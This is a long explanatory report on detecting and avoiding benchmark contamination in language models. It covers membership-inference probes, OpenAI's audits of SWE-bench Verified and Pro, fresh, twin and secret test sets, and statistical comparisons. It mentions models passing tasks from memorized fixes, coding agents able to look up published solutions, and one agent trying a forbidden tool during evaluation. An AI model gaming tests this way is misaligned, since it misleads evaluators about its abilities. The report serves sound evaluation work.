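All these probes work best when the training data contained the test word for word. Ertan and colleagues used other language models to reword training texts without changing their meaning, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the reworded versions. They tested it with nine membership-inference methods, using the original texts as queries. The methods detected far less than when the model had trained on the originals, although it had learned much the same content. Some training data, including Soofi's, already contains web pages that language models have rephrased, so contamination can escape these probes without anyone intending to cheat.

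*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that even when paraphrases count as members, someone who can add text to the training data can choose it so that the methods give the wrong answer about a particular text. This pushed the accuracy of existing methods well below random guessing.

Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem, because developers now use it to train almost all leading models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) leaked half the questions from six tests to a 7-billion-parameter model, along with answers written by a stronger model. This raised its average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. They then measured how well ten detection methods could tell the leaked half from the other half. LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model, reached an AUC of 0.89. A simpler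 method, based on the probability the model assigned to its own answers, reached 0.75.

After the model then went through a short round of reinforcement learning on unrelated questions, LiRA fell to 0.80 and the simpler method to 0.61. With more reinforcement learning, the simpler method dropped close to chance, but the advantage from the leak mostly remained. The model scored 45.6%, about 5 points more than one that had gone through the same training without the leaked questions.

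The researchers traced the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the model. With clipping, the model became more confident about its answers to the unseen questions, until those questions looked like the seen ones. Without clipping, the simpler method lost about 2 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) instead of 14. Companies use clipping to keep training stable, so they could hide a leak without meaning to.

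Leaks at the end of training were even harder to find. When Wang and colleagues trained four finished reasoning models on test questions with worked solutions, the models' average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but almost every detection method did about as well as guessing. The training also made the models more confident about similar questions they hadn't seen, so the two groups of questions were hard to tell apart.

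A developer might also use test questions in reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that most existing detection methods fail in this case, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than making a particular text more probable. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a short round of such training didn't raise scores significantly, so it may be less of a concern than leaked solutions. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters, and nobody has measured how well the results carry over to commercial models. Those models go through far more reinforcement learning, so traces of contamination are probably fainter in them.

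### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most prominent use of probes on commercial models is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026). Each task in the benchmark comes from a problem that someone reported and a programmer later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, but never sees the tests used to grade it. It passes if its changes to the code make the tests for that problem succeed without breaking anything that worked before.

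OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older tasks and keeping 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one.

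They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or 82 tasks. In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution needn't have. One task, for example, fails any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gives 59.4% as the share of the whole benchmark, but OpenAI audited only the hard tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500.

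Flawed tasks can help detect contamination, because a model that passes one may have been trained on details of the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, had tests that required an option named "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that such an option might have appeared around Django 4.1 or 4.2. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing SWE-bench, but that knowledge would still give it an advantage it wouldn't have on new or private software.

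OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. It gave GPT-5 the task's number, description, original fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized, and could change its approach after each one. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

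All three models recalled specifics of some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash got only a task's number. It reproduced details of the description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. This is very hard to explain without overlap.
- GPT-5.2 got part of a sentence saying that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It produced the two new lines of the fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines slightly too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username elsewhere.
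- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code below it, word for word, from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix deleted those lines, so they were in the code that any model doing the task would receive. The quotation shows that Claude had memorized part of Astropy, but it is weak evidence that it knew the fix.

The audit is strong evidence that the benchmark's tasks had reached all three companies' training data in some form. It doesn't measure how many points this added to any model's score. OpenAI says models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but doesn't say how much more likely or how many of the 500 tasks each model recalled. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible tasks only because of overlap with its training data, they would account for 6.2 points of its score, though overlap could also have helped with ordinary tasks. There is no comparable number for Claude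 or Gemini, so the audit can't show whether overlap changed the ranking of the three models.

OpenAI competes with the companies it audited. It designed the probe, chose the models and used its own model to ask the questions. The Decoder notes that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, which gives OpenAI a possible strategic reason to retire it. However, the audit also implicates OpenAI's own model, and others can use the published prompts to check the examples. Independent researchers had already raised similar concerns in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), which tested whether models could name the file to fix from the problem report alone. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after the same probe found fewer and milder cases there.

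Scores on SWE-bench Verified have risen since then. If the 82 flawed tasks had been unsolvable without inside knowledge, a model without it could not have scored above 83.6%. R&D World (2026) lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 must have solved at least 59 of the 82. It may have remembered the original fixes. It may also be good at guessing what a project's maintainers would do, or the engineers may have been too pessimistic. The score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

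Anthropic tried to estimate how much memorization affected its benchmark comparison. According to *swe bench*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude model rated each solution from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to come from memory. If any compared model's solution to a task was flagged, Anthropic dropped that task from every model's score. At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8–15% of the tasks and narrowed the new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. This is better than quoting a few memorized fixes because it shows how the comparison changes. But Anthropic was judging its own models, and the filter would miss a solution if the model remembered the idea of a fix but wrote the code differently.

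### A positive result counts for more than a negative one

Companies have dropped tests because of signs of contamination. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. *Section 6*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, says that Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images, because it couldn't resolve its concerns about contamination. Both decisions were reasonable even though neither company knew how much overlap with the training data had inflated the scores. Once a model can recite a test's questions or solutions, its developer can't assume that the score measures performance on unseen tasks.

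A negative result changes an evaluator's estimate much less than a positive one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival trained its model on a test, and uses a probe that never flags a clean model and catches 40% of models that did train on the test. If the probe finds nothing, the probability falls only to 37.5%. If paraphrasing or reinforcement learning has weakened the traces so much that the probe catches just 5%, the probability falls only to 48.7%.

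*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) also concludes that probing a closed model can't verify that a test was absent from its training data. Its proposed form for reporting scores therefore accepts "unknown" as an answer. When a probe finds nothing in a closed model, "unknown" is usually the honest entry.

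## Test questions written after the model was trained

Probing a closed model rarely settles whether it trained on a test, but an evaluator can avoid the problem by using questions written after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. To build such a test, the evaluator finds the latest cutoff, collects only material created after that date, and replaces the questions regularly, because later models may train on them.

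Questions used to compare models need to be newer than the training data of all of them. If one model's data ends in March and another's in August, questions written in May are absent from the first model's data but may be in the second's, so comparing the two requires questions from September or later.

Published training cutoffs can be earlier than the real ones, as with GPT-6 Astra, so a model's release date is a safer limit. A model can't have trained on questions written after its release unless the developer has since updated it. Anyone can check a release date, but evaluators have to trust the developer about the cutoff. The evaluator must, however, discard questions written between the end of training and the release, most of which would have been usable.

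In 2023, GPT-4 solved old Codeforces problems but not new ones, an early sign that dates matter. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI had claimed there was no contamination in its Codeforces results. Researchers who later tested GPT-4 more thoroughly found that its performance fell sharply on problems published after September 2021 at every level of difficulty, so the drop was probably not due to the newer problems being harder. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) extended the comparison to Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles. Codeforces has published problems steadily since 2010 and Project Euler since 2001, so researchers could compare GPT models on problems from before and after the models' training cutoffs.

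### Benchmarks that keep replacing their questions

Several current benchmarks apply this idea continuously. LiveBench, a general test of language models, adds new questions at regular intervals. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so an evaluator can score each model only on problems newer than its training cutoff. MathArena uses problems from mathematics competitions for people. *MathArena* (2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025, and concludes that the models had made substantial progress and that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks.

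Competitions are a good source of new questions because their organizers already write original, difficult problems and check the answers. But the seven contests averaged only 23 problems each, so one problem moves a model's score on a typical contest by more than 4 percentage points.

SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark run by the cloud company Nebius, gets many more questions by collecting them automatically. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, started with about 450,000 code changes that programmers had proposed in response to reported problems in open-source Python projects. They kept changes that the project had accepted and that added or modified tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, which succeeded for at least one task in 31% of projects. Finally, the researchers kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's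 fix and all the failing tests passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, and the benchmark uses a small selection of recent ones.

The SWE-rebench team runs every model itself, five times, with the same harness. It marks a result as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks is older than the model's release. Badertdinov and colleagues also ran seven models with downloadable weights on SWE-bench Verified, so the two benchmarks can be compared directly:

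| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

The scores fell a lot, but the ranking hardly changed. Two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, and each pair differed by at most a point on the new tasks, less than the variation between runs. The older ranking was therefore roughly right for these models, even if contamination had inflated the scores.

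The table doesn't show how much of the fall came from contamination. People had checked the SWE-bench Verified tasks by hand, while Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each new task was fair. Its judgments of whether a task's tests were correct matched those of human reviewers 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Some of the new tasks are probably impossible, which lowers every model's score. The most suspicious result is that DeepSeek's March version led its December version by 4.5 points on the public test but not on the new tasks. The evidence supports little more than Badertdinov and colleagues' conclusion that contamination might have inflated some scores.

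In the ranking that SWE-rebench (2026) published for February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%. The table sets four other models beside their SWE-bench Verified scores as listed by Steel.dev, a website that collects published results. Most of those scores come from the developers:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 62.3% |
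| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 60.7% |

The four models are within a point of each other on the public test and almost 10 points apart on the new one. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* makes a similar comparison and takes it as a strong sign that some models had seen SWE-bench problems in training. That could be true of MiniMax, but the February set had only 57 tasks, so MiniMax's 10-point deficit to GPT-5.2 amounts to five or six tasks. A score of 60% has a standard error of about 6.5 points from the choice of tasks alone, though part of this cancels when two models attempt the same tasks. The much smaller errors on the leaderboard, such as 0.66 points for Opus, cover only the variation between runs. The developers also used their own harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, which could have helped some models more than others.

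Fresh tasks still had the clear advantage that models could fail them. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), last updated on 1 September, the top three models scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, with four tasks separating first from third. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches, with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. That would cut the standard error from 6.5 points to about 4.7.

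### Twin test sets and GSM1k

A fresh test set measures how well models do on new questions, but not how much a public score was inflated, because the new questions may be harder. A twin test set is built to avoid this problem by matching an older public test in content and difficulty. The public-private gap is a model's score on the public test minus its score on the twin. If the match is perfect, the twin score estimates u, the model's accuracy on unseen questions, and the gap estimates the inflation, s(m − u).

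The best-known twin is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI commissioned for about $180,000 to match GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Writers saw three GSM8K questions of a given estimated difficulty and, without help from language models, wrote new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each question without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Language models do worse with larger numbers, so the team also removed questions until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 draft questions.

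The team then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K questions and one GSM1k question picked out the GSM1k question 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions and 4.36 GSM1k questions, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. The team also tested two models whose training data is older than GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. This last check was weak because one of the models, GPT-2, got less than 1% right on both.

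The largest drop was 8 points. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

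All six of Microsoft's Phi models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k, by between 1.1 and 6.3 points. Every Mistral model except the largest also did worse, by up to 3.5 points. For a model that scores about 80%, the gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points means little for one model but more when nearly every model in a family drops.

The leading models of the time had almost no gap between their scores on the public test and on the new questions. Their developers may have cleaned their data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the public questions whether or not they had seen them. The researchers favour the second explanation, because Mistral is unlikely to have removed GSM8K only from the data for its largest model. A gap near zero is therefore evidence that the public score is fair, but not that the model never saw the test.

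The researchers also found a moderate relationship in which models with larger gaps tended to give the GSM8K questions a higher probability, a sign of familiarity. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they had trained on a few GSM8K questions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but didn't give the questions an especially high probability. The researchers suspect that it learned GSM8K's chains of reasoning indirectly, through synthetic training data.

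### What researchers have found since

The gap depends heavily on the harness. When the GSM1k team used a different prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct's gap fell from 6.2 points to 2.3. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's gap went from −3.1 to 6.4 because the first prompt suited the model badly. It scored 18.7% on GSM8K with that prompt and 76.0% with the second. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (2025) reports something similar with a different revision of GSM8K. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had a significant gap when told to answer without reasoning, and none when they could work through the problem. Memorized answers apparently matter most when a model has no chance to calculate.

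*Excess Separability* explains that a score gap could also mean that GSM1k is harder than GSM8k in some way that its makers didn't measure. It proposes training a classifier on superficial features of the questions, without using the language model under test. The match is good if the classifier can't tell the two sets apart. Otherwise, the features it relies on show where the sets differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the GSM1k study doesn't guarantee that the questions were new to every model.

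GSM-Symbolic, another variation on GSM8K, shows how new questions can mislead when they don't closely match the originals. Its creators turned GSM8K questions into templates, generated versions with different names and numbers, and reported that 25 models did consistently worse on them. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 models with downloadable weights and found a statistically significant change in only eight. It also found that the new questions tended to use larger numbers than GSM8K, a difference the GSM1k team had taken care to avoid in its answers. Some of the models that did worse had trouble with arithmetic, so their lower scores don't show that they had memorized the originals.

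GSM1k is also no longer private. Its creators withheld the questions at first and promised to publish them by June 2025, and they are now on Hugging Face in Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still describes GSM1k as having "zero possibility" of being in existing training data, and treats drops of 2 to 7 points by the SDAR-Chat models as a sign of memorization. The drops are real, but for newer models, GSM1k is likely to understate the gap because they may have trained on both GSM8K and GSM1k.

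### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on a public test of 1,000 questions and on a twin of the same size:

| Model | Public test | Twin | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 84% | 76% | 8 |
| B | 80% | 79% | 1 |

Model A leads by 4 points on the public test, and model B leads by 3 on the twin. To find out how much of this could be chance, the evaluator needs the standard error of each score. For a score p on n questions, the variance (the square of the standard error) is p(1 − p)/n. The difference between the two gaps combines all four scores, so its standard error is the square root of the four variances added together:

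√[(0.84 × 0.16 + 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21)/1,000] ≈ 0.025

This is about 2.5 points. The gaps differ by 7 points, or 2.8 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. (The calculation treats the four scores as independent. Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes the true error somewhat smaller.)

The evaluator can be fairly confident that A's public score is inflated compared with B's, but much less confident that B is the better model. B's 3-point lead on the twin has a standard error of 1.9 points, so two equally good models would differ by that much roughly one time in ten. A's public lead therefore shouldn't count for much, and B may be slightly better.

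The gap also gives a rough estimate of how much of the public test leaked. If the twin is a perfect match and A answered every leaked question correctly, about a third of the test leaked, since 0.08/(1 − 0.76) = 0.33.

Comparing two models' gaps between a public test and a new test modeled on it is safer than interpreting one model's gap. If A's gap were 8 points and B's were 1, the difference would be 7. If the new test were 3 points harder for both models, A's score inflation would be 5 points and B's would be −2, but the difference would still be 7. The comparison doesn't help if the new test is harder for only one model. For example, if it contained larger numbers and A were bad at arithmetic, A would have a bigger gap even if it had never seen the public questions.

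### How fresh tests go wrong

A test is fresh only for a particular version of a model. If a company retrains a product without changing its name, questions that were new in January may be in the training data by June. Evaluators should therefore test a dated version where the company offers one, as SWE-rebench did with "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". Testing also sends the questions to the company, so they may not be fresh for its next model unless it agrees not to keep them.

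Requiring every task to be newer than the model can exclude the models people most want to compare. The version of GPT-5.4 in SWE-rebench's February ranking dates from 5 March 2026, after every task in the set. OpenAI probably didn't train it on tasks from the previous few weeks, but outsiders can't verify that. Waiting for newer tasks solves the problem, but a newer model may be out by then.

New questions can also repeat old material. A competition may reuse an idea from an earlier one, and Zhang and colleagues point out that test questions drawn from old Wikipedia text or written by an AI model may not be new in substance. GSM1k's writers were told not to paraphrase the examples they saw. In forecasting, a new series can be predictable from related series over the same period, and the cleanest solution is to ask about the future. Meyer and colleagues explain that entrants in the M6 forecasting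 competition predicted the future values of financial assets, which nobody could have put in a training set.

In some fields, the right answers change too. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cite law that has since changed. In one 2014 case, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment, and the court refused because the law then didn't list siblings among the heirs. The 2015 version does, so a model that applies current law would grant the claim, and the grader would mark it wrong. *NitiBench+* therefore attaches a date to every question and grades the answer against the law in force on that day. Without such dates, a model trained on newer data could score lower for knowing more recent law.

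Difficulty can also drift from one batch of questions to the next. The table compares the scores of five models on SWE-rebench in consecutive months, with January's from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, a copy of that month's results:

| Model | January 2026 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% |
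| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% |

These scores rose by 12 to 21 points in a month because the tasks and the harness had changed, not because the models had improved that much. The team had removed the limit of 80 steps per task, taken a worked demonstration out of the prompt, and started supplying the names of functions that the tests call for some tasks. The last change was an improvement, because hidden names were a flaw OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. But some models gained much more than others. GLM-5 was 5 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January and almost 3 points ahead in February. Because the tasks and the harness changed at the same time, the scores don't show which caused the reversal.

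A fresh test can fail if the model is able to look up the answers online. SWE-rebench's tasks come from public projects whose programmers have already published the fix, so a coding agent that can search the web might find it. The SWE-rebench team turns off web search in Claude Code and Codex, two coding products that it tests alongside the models. Junie, a third product, had no such setting, so the team checked by hand that it hadn't searched beyond the project's GitHub page. In the November 2025 round, Claude Code sometimes tried to use a forbidden tool or asked for permission, and ran out of time on one or two of the 47 tasks. An evaluator who tests a chatbot through its website may have no way to tell whether it searched.

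Replacing the questions also makes it harder to measure progress. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a drawback of regularly updated tests, along with the cost of writing new questions. A model that scored 50% on last year's questions can't be compared directly with one that scores 60% on this year's. SWE-rebench has retired many older models, and 63 of the 97 entries on its February leaderboard have no score for that month. An evaluator can reduce this problem by running one or two older models on every new batch and reporting how far ahead of them each new model is. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January and 5.3 points ahead in February, even though both models' scores rose by more than 12 points.

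## Secret test sets and who keeps them

A test built on fresh questions needs a constant supply of them. A secret test set lasts longer. Its keeper withholds the questions from the public and from developers, and can reuse them to compare new models with old ones. In return, outsiders have to trust the keeper. How much trust they need depends on five choices:

| Choice | Options | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
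| What to hide | Only the answers, or the questions too | Developers who can read the questions can work out the answers |
| Who keeps the test | A public agency, a company or volunteers | The keeper may gain if a particular model wins |
| How models reach it | The keeper runs the software, or sends the questions to the developer's servers | The developer may store the questions |
| How often a developer may try | Without limit, or once in a set period | With enough attempts, a model can score well by luck |
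| What to publish | Only scores, or also the test's design and sample questions | Outsiders can't tell what the test measures |

### NIST's face-recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the speaker-recognition evaluations described earlier, also tests face-recognition software on photographs that it keeps secret. Most entrants are companies. They send NIST their finished software but not its training data, so NIST has to test the software without knowing what it was trained on. One part of the program, which tests whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person, covered more than 350 algorithms by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

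In its face recognition tests, NIST runs every algorithm on its own computers. A developer signs an agreement, adapts its software to an interface that NIST publishes, and sends an encrypted copy. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) lists the other rules. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the test images or contact any server. If NIST catches a program trying to make a connection, it stops all of that developer's tests and deletes the reports. The test photographs therefore never reach the companies. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Grother calls this the gold standard because it "reduces the opportunities to cheat".

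Each score from a secret test reveals information about the test, because a developer can keep the changes that raised the score and drop the rest. NIST therefore accepts one submission per developer every four months. In the Kuaishou contest, by contrast, the average team made about 97 submissions in a single round.

Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had much looser rules. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite reports that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each one's score by a standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 4 points too high, even if nobody had seen a question in advance.

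NIST's results support only claims about whole systems. Developers submit compiled programs, so NIST's report can't describe how the algorithms work (NIST, 2020). Claims about systems are enough for an airport choosing software, but it should look at results for the kind of photograph it uses, because rankings vary by photograph type. In the March 2026 update, an algorithm from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest error rate on mugshots but came 14th on visa photographs with the face turned well to one side.

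Secret photographs may still not be new to every algorithm. A developer could have obtained the same pictures elsewhere, or other pictures of the same people, and NIST can't check without seeing the training data. Such overlap is less likely to matter with millions of images than with a few hundred. NIST's 2019 study of how accuracy varies between demographic groups used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.

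Relying on one keeper also risks interruptions. Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate* reported that NIST suspended the tests and processed no submissions when the US government shut down in October 2025. Companies that time their product launches to new results had to wait.

### Private questions, public design

Truong and colleagues want AI benchmarks to follow a similar pattern, with private content and a public design. They define content as the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that combines the results into one score. The design covers the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that its scores reflect that ability.

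Their model is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps the questions confidential, but it publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Someone who has never seen a live question can therefore judge whether the exam is useful. NIST also publishes a good deal about its test design, and its FAQ names public collections that contain mugshots and press photographs like those it uses.

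The argument for secrecy draws on economics. Truong and colleagues describe a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer rewards a worker according to several performance measures. If the employer announces the formula, the worker concentrates on whatever pays best. If the employer says it will pick one of two formulas at random, the worker has to spread their effort. In the model, the random choice can work better than the best announced formula when the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks come easily. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know which skills a benchmark weights most heavily has to improve all of them.

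Some researchers prefer to publish everything. According to Truong and colleagues, they argue that any hidden part can conceal bias and favours whoever has privileged access, and that frequent new questions deal with contamination better than secrecy does. Truong and colleagues reply that a public design is enough for outside scrutiny. It may not be enough for finding mistakes.

Benchmark faults tend to be in the answer key and the scoring rule, and the proposal treats both as private. OpenAI's engineers could find the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them.

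### The three parts of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI recommended in February 2026 in place of SWE-bench Verified, is partly public and partly secret. Its creators at Scale AI, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | What Scale AI publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 731 | 11 public projects | Tasks and scores |
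| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases, mostly from startups | Scores only |

For the public and held-out sets, Deng and colleagues chose only projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL. These licences require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it on the same terms, so the researchers expected companies to avoid training on it. But the code is on the open web, where crawlers can still collect it. In its February probe, OpenAI found some signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro.

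The held-out set is only partly secret. Scale AI hides which changes it turned into tasks, but the projects and the programmers' original solutions are public, so a model could have been trained on all of them. The set can therefore show whether developers have trained models on the published task files, but not whether they have trained them on the underlying code.

The commercial set is a better check on whether a model has already seen the code, because that code isn't public. Model developers could still have received some of it if a startup's programmers used an AI coding assistant whose maker trains on what users send.

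### Why scores on Pro are lower

When Scale AI launched SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public set and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1%. Both had scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks in Pro are much harder, so models would have scored lower on it even if no task from either test had leaked, and the drop doesn't measure how much they had memorized. Of the 500 tasks in Verified, 161 need a change of only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded small edits from Pro, and its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Pro also covers several programming languages, while Verified uses only Python.

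The harness also affects scores. On Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, GPT-5 now scores 41.8% on the same public set where it first scored 23.3%. Scale Labs gives most models up to 250 steps per task with no cost limit, but ran others with a cost cap and only 50 steps. A change in these settings is the most likely reason GPT-5's score rose.

The public-private gap on this benchmark needs similar care. The software vendor Morph copied Scale AI's scores for the commercial set on 14 September 2026, and Wombatech has an earlier copy of the same page. Set beside the public leaderboard, they give these results:

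| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap | Same harness on both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 22.5 | Step limits may differ |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 | Step limits may differ |
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 14.9% | 26.9 | Step limits may differ |

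The largest gaps between public and commercial scores are probably the least informative. GPT-5's 14.9% on the commercial set dates from the launch, when Scale Labs reported a public score of 23.1%, a gap of only 8 points. The gap more than tripled because the public score rose while the commercial score stayed the same. Morph singles out Claude Opus 4.5 for its sharp fall, but some of that fall may have the same cause.

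The three models that Scale AI ran with the same harness, mini-swe-agent, are easier to compare. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public set and trailed it by 3.7 on the commercial set. That 10.9-point swing is about 2.2 standard errors if the four scores are independent, which is moderate evidence that the public set favors GPT-5.4 relative to Opus. One possible reason is overlap with training data. Another is that the private codebases may suit Opus better, since nobody matched the two sets for difficulty or type of work. With only 276 commercial tasks, Opus's 3.7-point lead there could easily be chance.

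The held-out set would give a cleaner comparison, because Deng and colleagues built it to mirror the public set and to check for overfitting. But Scale Labs keeps those results for internal use and doesn't plan to put them on the leaderboard. Publishing one overall score per model would reveal very little about the tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Later in 2026, OpenAI examined the 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and together classed 249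 as broken (34.1%).

OpenAI found four main kinds of fault. Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, some instructions left out requirements that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer, and other instructions were misleading. In one task, the instructions showed a line of text beginning with one space, but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail. These three kinds of fault lower scores, while the fourth, tests that check too little, raises them by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged the fourth kind to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

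The 30% estimate may be too low, because reviewers looked closely only at tasks the filter had flagged, and any faults it missed are not counted. OpenAI was also judging a test on which it competes, as it was in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. It reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and Wombatech's copy lists the same 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. But the example with the extra space is easy to check and clearly a fault.

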